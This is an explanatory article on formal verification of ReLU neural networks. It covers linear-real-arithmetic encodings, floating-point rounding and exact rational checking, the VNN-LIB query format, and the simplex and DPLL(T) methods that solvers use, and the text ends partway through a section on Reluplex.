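# Formal verification of neural networks with linear real arithmetic and exact rational checking

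## What a neural network verifier decides, and in which arithmetic

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region normally contains more inputs than anyone could run. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof automatically. If the network consists of piecewise-linear operations, as very many do, the verifier can work with linear equations and inequalities joined by "or". Good algorithms for such problems existed long before deep learning.

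*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to networks with 300 hidden nodes, when dedicated tools managed 10 to 20. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers and 3,618 problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. Most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, for speed. In a proof, a single rounded number can lead a verifier to "prove" a false statement, although rounding rarely matters in ordinary computing. Exact fractions remove that danger but take more time and memory.

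### Networks

A feed-forward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output, the node then applies an activation function. The relevant one here is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If x is the list of values that enter a hidden layer, W the table of its weights and b the list of its biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), entry by entry. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification does not change them.

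Katz and colleagues give the example of a very small network with one input x, two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that adds the two. Only ReLU(x) is active when x is positive, so the output is x. Only ReLU(−x) is active when x is negative, so the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x. This function is piecewise linear, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines as having an input space that divides into separate regions with one linear formula on each. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, since only linear operations remain once the state of every ReLU is fixed. The search for a violation can take a long time because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

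Researchers have tested verifiers longest on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing it with 45 small networks, together under 3 MB. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all lead to five outputs, which are scores for the five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because the developers discretized two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft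 lose vertical separation, and trained one network for each combination of values. The networks are tiny by present standards, but VNN-COMP 2026 still used them, with ten properties that make 186 separate problems.

### Properties and queries

A property consists of an input region (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition). In an ACAS Xu example from Albarghouthi, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. Low scores are good, so the property rules out needless alarms about a distant, slow aircraft. Another common property is local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance δ of a given point to receive the same label as that point.

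Both properties are statements about all inputs in a region. A verifier negates the property and looks for one input that breaks it. The network and the negated property together form a query. For the ACAS Xu example, the query is whether some input in the region gives "clear of conflict" a score of 1,500 or more. For robustness, the negation contains an "or" because any of the other labels may score higher than the right one. VNN-COMP treats every specification as the definition of a counterexample.

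*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the field's standard query language, formally defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of values to the network's inputs makes all of the query's assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that version 1.0 was a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic (LRA). In LRA one may multiply variables by rational constants, add the results, compare the sum with another constant, and join such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but not multiply two variables together. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether such formulas have a solution. The ReLU fits into LRA because it is an "or" of two linear cases, though the full encoding takes some care.

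### SAT and UNSAT

SAT means that some input violates the property, and UNSAT means that none does, so the property holds. For the absolute-value network, Katz and colleagues check whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Their procedure stops at x = 0.5 and returns SAT. If the query had been for an output of 1.5 or more from an input between −1 and 1, the answer would have been UNSAT.

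A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. Many fast methods are sound but not complete. The simplest, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for each node in turn. If x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two nodes are never active together, but interval arithmetic bounds each node separately and doesn't use this fact. It therefore cannot prove that the sum stays below 1.5, and must answer "unknown". A complete verifier would split the query into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU active and one with it inactive (a case split), and would find a maximum of 1 in each.

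A verifier that is complete in theory may still run out of time in practice. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and their own complete tool timed out on two of the ten ACAS Xu properties, on four of the 45 networks for one and on the only network tested for the other. Verifiers can also be unsound, sometimes by design. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, samples the network's outputs, uses optimisation to push the extremes further, and reports UNSAT if the resulting range contains no violation. The true range may be wider than the one it finds, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

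A SAT verdict deserves more trust than an UNSAT verdict because it comes with an input, which anyone who has the network can run to check the result. When Katz and colleagues obtained SAT for another of the ACAS Xu properties, the input gave them a concrete situation in which the network departed from the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation. Under the definition that Roy and colleagues give, a solver returns either a satisfying assignment or only the judgement that the query is unsatisfiable, so whoever receives an UNSAT verdict has to trust the entire program that produced it.

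The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this imbalance. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool provides a valid counterexample. An UNSAT result stands unless another tool refutes it. In 2026 a late bug in a verifier called Agate corrupted its counterexamples, and it lost points. A comparable bug that produced false UNSAT results might have gone unnoticed. The programs themselves have not become easier to trust either. For example, the developers of vibecheck, that year's runner-up, "vibe-coded" it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

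One remedy is to test verifiers on queries with known answers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe two such collections in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers planted where the standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every query in it was SAT, so any UNSAT answer indicated a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier, but they cannot show that an UNSAT answer to a new query is correct. To show that, the verifier has to supply a certificate that a separate program can check.

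### Rational, real and floating-point numbers

A rational number is a fraction of two integers, such as 1/3 or −7/20. The real numbers are all the points on the number line, including those that can't be written as such fractions, like √2 and π. If linear constraints with rational constants have a real solution, they also have a rational one. A solver that works only with fractions can therefore decide questions about functions on the real numbers.

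A floating-point number has the form s · bᵉ. The significand s has a fixed number of digits, the base b is nearly always 2, and the exponent e shifts the point. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so an exact verifier can read a network's stored weights without loss. Some fractions, such as 1/10, have no finite binary expansion, so a computer using binary floating point stores an approximation of them.

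Most operations on floating-point numbers end in a rounding step. For example, a toy machine that keeps four binary digits in the significand can store 16, as binary 1000 times 2, and 18, as binary 1001 times 2, but nothing in between. If it adds 1 to 16, the exact sum is 17, or 10001 in binary, which is one digit too long. 17 lies halfway between 16 and 18, and the usual rule breaks such ties in favour of the significand that ends in 0, so the machine stores 16. If it then subtracts 16, it gets 0, where exact arithmetic gives 1. If it instead subtracts 16 from 16 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

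The same thing happens on real hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 instead of 1 in double precision (the 64-bit format) with rounding downwards. The result depends on the order of the operations, so two programs that add the same numbers can give different results. The error of a single step is small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard bound, which says that with p binary digits in the significand, rounding to nearest changes a result by at most a fraction 2⁻ᵖ of its value, except in cases of overflow or extremely small results. That fraction is 1/16 for the toy machine and about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the 32-bit format. The error becomes a problem when a later subtraction removes the large number and leaves the error behind.

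### The two places where rounding enters

Murray points out that rounding needs attention both in the verifier's own computation and in the running of the network. One small network can illustrate both. It has an input x, a hidden node h = ReLU(x + 16) and an output y = h − 16. In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every x above −16.

Rounding in the verifier's own computation can make its answer wrong. The property that y is at most 0.5 while x runs from 0 to 1 is false, since x = 1 gives y = 1. A verifier that computes its limits in the toy machine's arithmetic adds 16 to the upper limit 1, gets 16, subtracts 16, and is left with an upper limit of 0 for y, so it wrongly reports UNSAT. A verifier that computes with fractions gets the upper limit 1 and cannot make this mistake. SMT solvers typically compute exactly, but Katz and colleagues say this is usually at least ten times slower, and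 they chose floating point for their own tool. They added safeguards against accumulated error but said that these do not guarantee soundness.

An exact verifier can still give the wrong verdict about a network that runs on the toy machine. The property here is that y is at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. The verifier reports UNSAT, which is correct for the function y = x, but the machine outputs 0 when x = 1. Exact rational checking removes rounding from the verifier but not from the network, so the verifier analyses a function that the machine does not compute. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Murray found counterexamples to the verdicts of a robustness certifier that computes in exact fractions and is itself formally verified.

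Roy and colleagues observe that many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although it will run in floating point. The query language VNN-LIB 2.0 now makes this distinction explicit by requiring users to declare a number type for each input and output. The type "float32" refers to the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Users who choose "real" let the solver analyse the idealised function instead, and acknowledge that the answer may be wrong for the running network.

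Rounding in the network also affects counterexamples, the only verdicts that a user can check by running the network. An input that violates a property in exact arithmetic may narrowly satisfy it when a computer runs the network, and vice versa. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's UNSAT result. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also uses finite-precision arithmetic.

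## Writing a network and a property as linear constraints

A query in linear real arithmetic describes one complete run of a network. It has a variable for each input, output and intermediate value, and constraints that hold only if the network computes those values from those inputs. Further constraints limit the query to runs that violate the property. An assignment that satisfies every constraint therefore contains a counterexample.

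### Two variables per node

Each node with a ReLU has two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and f for the value that leaves it. (From here on, b no longer stands for the biases, which are constants.) A linear equation sets b equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus the node's bias. An output node normally has no ReLU, so one variable and one equation are enough for it. The ReLU itself becomes a disjunction of two linear cases:

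(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)

The first case is the active state and the second is the inactive state. Both apply when b = 0, which is harmless because both then give f = 0. With this overlap, the encoding needs no strict inequalities.

An ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs becomes a formula with 610 variables, 305 equations and 300 disjunctions. The formula's size grows in proportion to the network's. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes the formula geometrically. Choosing one case from each disjunction leaves only linear constraints, whose solutions form a polyhedron (a region with flat faces). The network's possible runs are the union of the polyhedra from all such choices.

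General SMT solvers accept the ReLU written as "if b ≥ 0 then b, else 0", and Katz and colleagues used this form when they compared their tool with such solvers. Their own tool instead accepts "f = ReLU(b)" as a separate type of constraint, alongside the linear ones. The two forms mean the same thing, but the second lets the solver postpone, and often avoid, choosing between the two cases.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a toy network that is small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs, two ReLUs one after the other, one output and no biases. The desired property is that no input with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1 produces an output between 0.25 and 0.5. The query looks for an input that does:

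```
Weighted sums:  b1 = x1 − x2      b2 = −2·f1      y = f2
First ReLU:     (b1 ≥ 0 and f1 = b1) or (b1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0)
Second ReLU:    (b2 ≥ 0 and f2 = b2) or (b2 ≤ 0 and f2 = 0)
Input region:   2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3      −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
Output range:   0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5
```

The first three lines describe the network and would be the same for any property. Once the inputs are fixed, these lines determine the value of every other variable. For example, if x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, then b1 is −1, so f1 is 0, and b2, f2 and y are also 0. That input lies outside the region in the fourth line. No input inside the region gives an output in the required range, so the query is UNSAT.

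### A variable for the gap between output and input

When a solver makes a case split on this formula, it has to add constraints to each half. In the active half, Isac, Barrett and their co-authors add the equation f = b and the bound b ≥ 0. A new equation is awkward for solvers based on Simplex, the classical algorithm for linear constraints, because they would have to extend Simplex's table of equations in the middle of the search.

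*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each ReLU an auxiliary variable a and adding the equation a = f − b once, at the start. Since a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, a is at least 0. To make the ReLU active, the solver sets the bounds b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0. Because a is also at least 0, the second bound forces a = 0, so f = b. To make the ReLU inactive, the solver sets b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. Both cases change only bounds, so the equations stay the same throughout the search. This is faster in practice. It also simplifies certificates, because the lists of multipliers that prove the different cases contradictory all have the same length, with one entry per equation.

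For the toy network, the added constraints are a1 = f1 − b1 and a2 = f2 − b2, with a1, a2, f1 and f2 all at least 0. Each disjunction then simplifies to "a ≤ 0 or f ≤ 0", since the conditions on b follow from the rest. If a is 0, then b equals f and can't be negative. If f is 0, then b equals −a and can't be positive.

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, shows that the same pattern can express the larger of any two values. To express y = max(p, q), one adds the variables y − p and y − q and requires both to be at least 0 and one of them to be at most 0. The ReLU is the special case in which p is the constant 0. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of a group of values, can be expressed by repeating this step.

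The auxiliary variable a also has an upper bound, which Isac, Refaeli and their co-authors compute as the upper bound of f minus the lower bound of b. This bound is always valid but seldom tight. If b lies between −1 and 1, the formula gives 2, although a can never exceed 1.

### A 0/1 variable

Mixed-integer solvers accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, but no "or". For these solvers, a variable d that can only be 0 or 1 records the state of the ReLU. The encoding also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on b, with l below 0 and u above 0. It consists of l ≤ b ≤ u and four more inequalities:

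```
f ≥ 0      f ≥ b      f ≤ u·d      f ≤ b − l·(1 − d)
```

If d is 1, the last inequality becomes f ≤ b. Combined with f ≥ b, this gives f = b. Since f ≥ 0, b is non-negative and the ReLU is active. The third inequality reduces to the known bound f ≤ u. If d is 0, the third inequality becomes f ≤ 0, so f is 0, and f ≥ b means b is zero or negative. The last inequality then reduces to the known bound b ≥ l. In both cases the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Gokavarapu proves this equivalence and concludes that the mixed-integer encoding of a whole network has a solution if and only if the LRA encoding has one, provided every bound is valid.

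That condition is essential because an invalid bound can exclude valid inputs. For example, the absolute-value network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. If a bug or a rounding error set the upper bound to 0.5 for both ReLUs, the constraints would exclude every input beyond ±0.5. A solver would then report that the output never reaches 0.8, even though it does at x = 0.8. Exact arithmetic in the solver wouldn't help, because the mistake is already in the formula. The encoding with "or" doesn't need bounds, but solvers usually add them for speed, and an invalid bound then has the same effect.

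Valid but loose bounds make the answer harder to find, though they do not change it. A mixed-integer solver normally begins by allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver can stop without a case split. Gokavarapu shows that the relaxed constraints confine the point (b, f) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along two sides of the triangle, and the third side is the line f = u(b − l)/(u − l). The further apart l and u are, the more incorrect values of f lie between this line and the ReLU.

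For the absolute-value network, the tightest bounds on both ReLU inputs are −1 and 1. The upper side of the triangle then limits ReLU(x) to (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) to (1 − x)/2. These limits sum to 1, so the relaxed problem shows that the output never exceeds 1, whereas interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2. With bounds of −2 and 2, the limits become (x + 2)/2 and (2 − x)/2, which sum to 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With bounds of −10 and 10, the sum is 10. The network and the input region are the same each time, but with either pair of looser bounds the solver has to split cases to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

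Katz and colleagues avoided computing bounds by using a single "very large" constant M for all ReLUs. This is valid as long as M exceeds every value that can occur, but the relaxed problem then barely constrains the ReLUs. They encoded eight simple satisfiable queries on ACAS Xu networks this way and gave them to the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Judging by its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it needed no case split and timed out whenever it needed one. The large constant probably contributed to the timeouts, but how much is unclear because they did not repeat the experiment with tight bounds.

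Tight bounds can also remove a ReLU from the problem. In an example from the slides, a node computes 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 1, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 4 and 7. The result lies between 11 and 22, so the ReLU is always active, and the single equation f = b replaces the disjunction. If a node's upper bound is 0 or less, f = 0 replaces it instead.

### Properties and their negations

To negate a property, we negate its output condition and leave the input region unchanged. The simplest output condition is a threshold. In Katz and colleagues' version of one such property, the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow intruder must be at most 1,500, so the query adds the single constraint that this score is greater than 1,500.

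Conditions on the ranking of the outputs usually take several queries. Another ACAS Xu property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The property fails if any of the other four advisories scores lower. Its negation is therefore an "or" of four inequalities, and the usual approach is to run a separate query for each. All four queries must be UNSAT to prove the property, and a single SAT result refutes it. Similarly, checking that a classifier with ten labels scores the correct one highest takes nine queries.

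A solver for full LRA could also accept the "or" directly, but many verifiers only accept conjunctions of property constraints. Some only accept bounds on single variables. For these, one adds a variable t, an equation that sets t equal to the difference between two scores, and a bound on t.

The opposite condition is easier to encode. If an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This property fails when that score is no higher than any of the other four, so one query with four inequalities is enough. The number of queries depends on the form of the negation. Another property requires either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. It fails exactly when one of the remaining three advisories scores lower than both, which takes three queries with two inequalities each. An "or" in the input region multiplies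 the number of queries. One property requires "clear of conflict" to score lowest for intruders far to either side. These intruders fall in two separate ranges of the angle, and each range needs a query for each of the four other advisories, for a total of eight.

Local robustness combines a ranking condition with a region around a given point p. If each input may differ from its value in p by at most δ, the region is a box described by two bounds per input, pᵢ − δ ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + δ. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network with five values of δ each, and proved robustness for 19 of the 25 combinations. At one point they found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved there was none for δ = 0.025. The largest safe distance at that point therefore lies between these values, and bisection would narrow the range.

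Global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce similar outputs, wherever they lie, so there is no fixed point p. The query contains two copies of the network with the same weights but separate variables, and it bounds the difference between the copies by −δ and δ for each input. The negated condition is that some output differs between the copies by more than a tolerance ε. A network with five outputs needs ten queries, one for each output and direction of difference. Each query has twice as many ReLUs as the original network and covers the whole input space instead of a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

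### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The negation of "at most 1,500" is "greater than 1,500", a strict inequality. The basic form of Simplex handles only =, ≤ and ≥, though extensions for strict inequalities exist. The slides list three of the five verifiers they compare (NeuroSAT, nnenum and Marabou) as not accepting strict constraints.

With such a tool, one can query for a score of at least 1,500 instead. UNSAT then proves that the score always stays below 1,500, which is slightly stronger than required. SAT may be a false alarm, because the solver can return an input with a score of exactly 1,500, which the property allows. Evaluating the network on that input in exact arithmetic shows whether it violates the property. The replacement constraint must include every violation of the original property. A query for scores of at least 1,500.001 would also avoid the strict inequality, but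 UNSAT would not rule out a score of 1,500.0005.

### The VNN-LIB format

Verifiers do not normally receive these constraints from the user. They receive the network in one file and the property in another, and write the constraints themselves. The network file is usually in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the property file in VNN-LIB. The current version of VNN-LIB is 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced on 14 December 2025. After a line with the version number, the toy query reads as follows in the new format:

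```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 2.0)  (<= X[0] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Y[0] 0.25) (<= Y[0] 0.5)))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output, and the other three give the input region and the negated property. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. Operators come before their arguments, as in the language of SMT solvers. The file contains no weights or ReLUs.

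This separation is deliberate. Roy and colleagues explain that it lets a verifier work on the same file that will later run in practice, instead of a copy rewritten as a formula. However, it also makes the meaning of a query depend on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group began writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by May 2026. Even an exact solver therefore depends on the program that turns the ONNX file into constraints. If that program misreads a layer, the verdict can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

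Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network, with one input list and one output list. To verify global robustness, users had to merge two copies of a network into a single ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they would run. A solver also could not reuse the bounds it found for one copy on the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks and mark one as "equal-to" another if both use the same file, or "isomorphic-to" another if they have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A query can also constrain values inside a network. The grammar includes strict and non-strict comparisons, "equal" and "not equal".

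### What linear arithmetic cannot express

Many common operations besides the ReLU can be written in LRA. Convolutions and average pooling are weighted sums with fixed weights. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, is a disjunction of two linear cases, like the ReLU. The absolute value and the sign function are also piecewise linear.

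The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent are not piecewise linear, because they contain exponentials. Katz and colleagues describe earlier work that replaced the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear approximation and refined it whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. An UNSAT answer is reliable only if the approximation encloses the true curve between an upper and a lower bound. If the approximation is only close to the curve, the solver may miss a violation that lies in the gap between them.

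Products of two variables are also outside LRA. They occur in the attention layers of language models, which multiply values that both depend on the input. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows products in the property too, so a query about a plain ReLU network can be non-linear. A verifier that doesn't support such queries can report this through the standard's command-line interface.

Whether the constraints are linear also depends on how distance is measured. The box used for robustness limits the largest change to any single input, which is linear. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes is also linear, but it needs one more variable per input. Each variable must be at least the change in its input and at least the negative of that change, and the sum of these variables must not exceed the limit. Euclidean distance requires squares, which are not linear, but a verifier can replace the Euclidean ball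 with the smallest box around it. If the result for the box is UNSAT, the ball contains no counterexample either, but a counterexample found in the box may lie in a corner outside the ball.

### Weights as exact fractions

LRA allows only rational constants, so Isac and colleagues define weights and biases as rational numbers in their 2025 paper. Stored floating-point weights are already rational, since each is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two.

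To convert a 32-bit (single-precision) weight to an exact fraction, the converter uses the number's sign bit, 8-bit exponent field and 23-bit fraction field. For the number closest to 0.1, the exponent field is 123 and the fraction field is 5,033,165. The converter adds 2²³ (8,388,608) to the fraction field to restore a leading 1 that the format omits, and gets 13,421,773. It then subtracts 150 from the exponent field (127 for the format's built-in offset and 23 for the length of the fraction field) and gets −27. The weight is therefore 13421773/2²⁷, or about 0.10000000149. Many programming languages have a function for this, such as `as_integer_ratio` in Python. To get whole-number coefficients, the converter can multiply each equation by the largest power of two among its denominators.

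Exporting the weights as decimals can change them. If the export program prints this weight as 0.1, an exact verifier reads 1/10, which is a different number. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any single-precision number, but only if the program reading them rounds to single precision. An exact verifier doesn't round, so it would read 0.100000001 literally and again get a different weight. To give the exact value, 13421773/2²⁷, the export program would have to print 27 digits after the decimal point.

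For example, this can change the verdict for a network with a single node that computes ReLU(w·x), where w is the single-precision number closest to 0.1 and x lies between 0 and 1. The property is that the output never exceeds 1/10. With w = 1/10, the query is UNSAT because the largest output, at x = 1, is exactly 1/10. With the true weight, the output at x = 1 is slightly more than 1/10, so the property is false. A solver given 1/10 as the weight would still report that the property holds, even though its arithmetic is correct. Differences this small matter only when a property holds or fails by a narrow margin, but exact arithmetic is also most useful in those cases.

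The constants in the property need the same care. In a VNN-LIB query of type "real", 0.1 means exactly 1/10, while the same decimal in the network's training code became the nearest floating-point number. Irrational constants such as π can't be written as exact fractions. Katz and colleagues have one property that should cover every angle from −π to π, but they wrote the limits as ±3.141592, which leaves out a strip of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians at each end. Limits of ±3.141593 would have covered the full circle.

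## How a solver searches the constraints

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, a query contains only linear equations and inequalities, which good algorithms decide quickly. The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of states. Solvers therefore pair an algorithm for linear constraints with a search that tries to rule out many combinations at once.

### Simplex

Textbooks usually present simplex as a way to maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints. A verifier needs only the first phase of simplex, which finds a solution to the constraints or shows that none exists. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) presents a version designed for SMT solvers. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, this version became the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3, Yices and CVC4.

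This version gives each linear expression its own variable, so that the remaining constraints are all bounds on single variables. Suppose we want an x between 0 and 2 and a y between 0 and 3 such that x + y is at least 4 and x − y is at least 1. The solver introduces s = x + y and t = x − y, with the bounds s ≥ 4 and t ≥ 1. The two equations form its table. The variables on the left, s and t, are called basic, and those on the right, x and y, are called non-basic. The solver also keeps a current value for each variable, initially 0. These values always satisfy the equations, and the non-basic variables always stay within their bounds, so only basic variables can be out of bounds.

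To repair a basic variable, the solver searches that variable's equation for a non-basic variable that can move it in the right direction without leaving its own bounds. The solver then pivots, which means it swaps the two variables by solving the equation for the non-basic one and substituting the result into the other equations. In the update, it sets the variable being repaired to the bound it violated and recalculates the rest.

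| Step | Equations | x | y | s | t | Out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s = x + y, t = x − y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s, t |
| Swap s and x, set s to 4 | x = s − y, t = s − 2y | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | x |
| Swap x and y, set x to 2 | y = s − x, t = 2x − s | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | t |

After the first swap, x is 4, above its limit of 2. In the equation x = s − y, s cannot go down because it is at its lower bound, but y can go up, so the solver swaps x and y. Now t is 0 but must be at least 1. In its equation, t = 2x − s, x is already at its upper bound and s is at its lower bound, so t cannot increase and the solver reports UNSAT.

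In general, simplex reports failure when a basic variable is below its lower bound, every non-basic variable with a positive coefficient in its equation is at its upper bound, and every one with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If the basic variable is above its upper bound, the non-basic variables must be at the opposite bounds. The result is reliable because pivots only rearrange the original equations. Without the condition on t, the solver would have stopped at x = 2 and y = 2 and returned SAT.

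The last equation also explains the failure. The bounds x ≤ 2, s ≥ 4 and t ≥ 1 cannot all hold, and the limits on y are not involved. Such an explanation is minimal, meaning that dropping any one of its bounds removes the contradiction.

Some ways of choosing swaps can make a solver return to the same table again and again. Dutertre and de Moura avoid this with Bland's rule, which puts the variables in a fixed order and always picks the earliest candidate. They prove that the procedure then always stops.

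To handle strict inequalities, Dutertre and de Moura replace t > 0 with t ≥ δ, where δ is a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number. Values and bounds then take the form c + kδ, and the solver compares them by c first, then by k if the c values are equal. If the example required t > 0 instead of t ≥ 1, the last row would still fail, because 0 is less than δ. With t ≥ 0 it would succeed. If a solution contains δ, the solver replaces δ with a small enough fraction at the end. For s > 4, with no condition on t, it would find x = 2 and y = 2 + δ, and any δ up to 1 keeps y within its limit. A verifier with this feature can check directly for a score above 1,500, without the false alarms at exactly 1,500.

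The search over ReLU states calls the linear solver many times with slightly different bounds. Older solvers added and removed rows of the table each time. In Dutertre and de Moura's version the equations never change, so the solver can undo a case by restoring the old bounds, without pivoting. On 1,343 benchmark problems with a one-hour limit each, their solver failed on 62, while Yices, the best of the earlier tools that handled the full range of problems, failed on 229. Dutertre and de Moura credit part of this gain to fast backtracking, along with simplifying the problems in advance and using derived bounds.

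### Guessing cases with DPLL(T)

An SMT solver leaves the "or" to a Boolean search. In the architecture known as DPLL(T), a SAT solver, which is a program for formulas with only true/false variables, proposes cases, and a theory solver tests them. For LRA, the theory solver is normally simplex. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two ReLUs. The property is that the output y never exceeds 0, so the query is:

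```
b1 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1      f1 = ReLU(b1)
b2 = x1 + x2 − 1               f2 = ReLU(b2)
y  = −f1 + f2 − 1              y > 0
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1                    −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2
```

Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true if the ReLU is active. Suppose the search begins by making the second ReLU inactive. Then f2 is 0 and y equals −f1 − 1, which is at most −1 because f1 is never negative. The linear solver reports a contradiction regardless of the first ReLU's state, so the SAT solver adds a learned clause requiring the second ReLU to be active. Bounds then show that the first must be active too, as explained below. Then y is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5, so the linear solver finds another contradiction. No case remains, so the answer is UNSAT after a single guess.

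Conflict analysis identifies the guesses that caused a contradiction. If the guesses for three ReLUs caused it, the solver learns a clause that requires at least one of the three to have the opposite state. This excludes an eighth of all combinations, however many ReLUs the network has. The solver can also skip irrelevant guesses when it backtracks. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver makes eight nested splits before it discovers a contradiction caused by the fifth. It can then undo the last three immediately, without trying their alternatives.

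Shorter explanations produce stronger clauses. Dutertre and de Moura report that two solvers with minimal explanations improved dramatically on a predecessor without them. Even so, Katz and colleagues found that general SMT solvers solved at most two of eight simple queries on the ACAS Xu neural networks, which they attributed to both the ReLU encoding and exact arithmetic.

### Reluplex: repairing ReLUs before splitting them

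Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, also lets a ReLU's output f differ from the correct value for its input b. It fixes bound violations first, then the violated ReLUs. To fix a ReLU, it sets b to f or f to max(0, b), pivoting first if the variable it changes is basic. This may push other variables out of bounds, which the solver must then fix.

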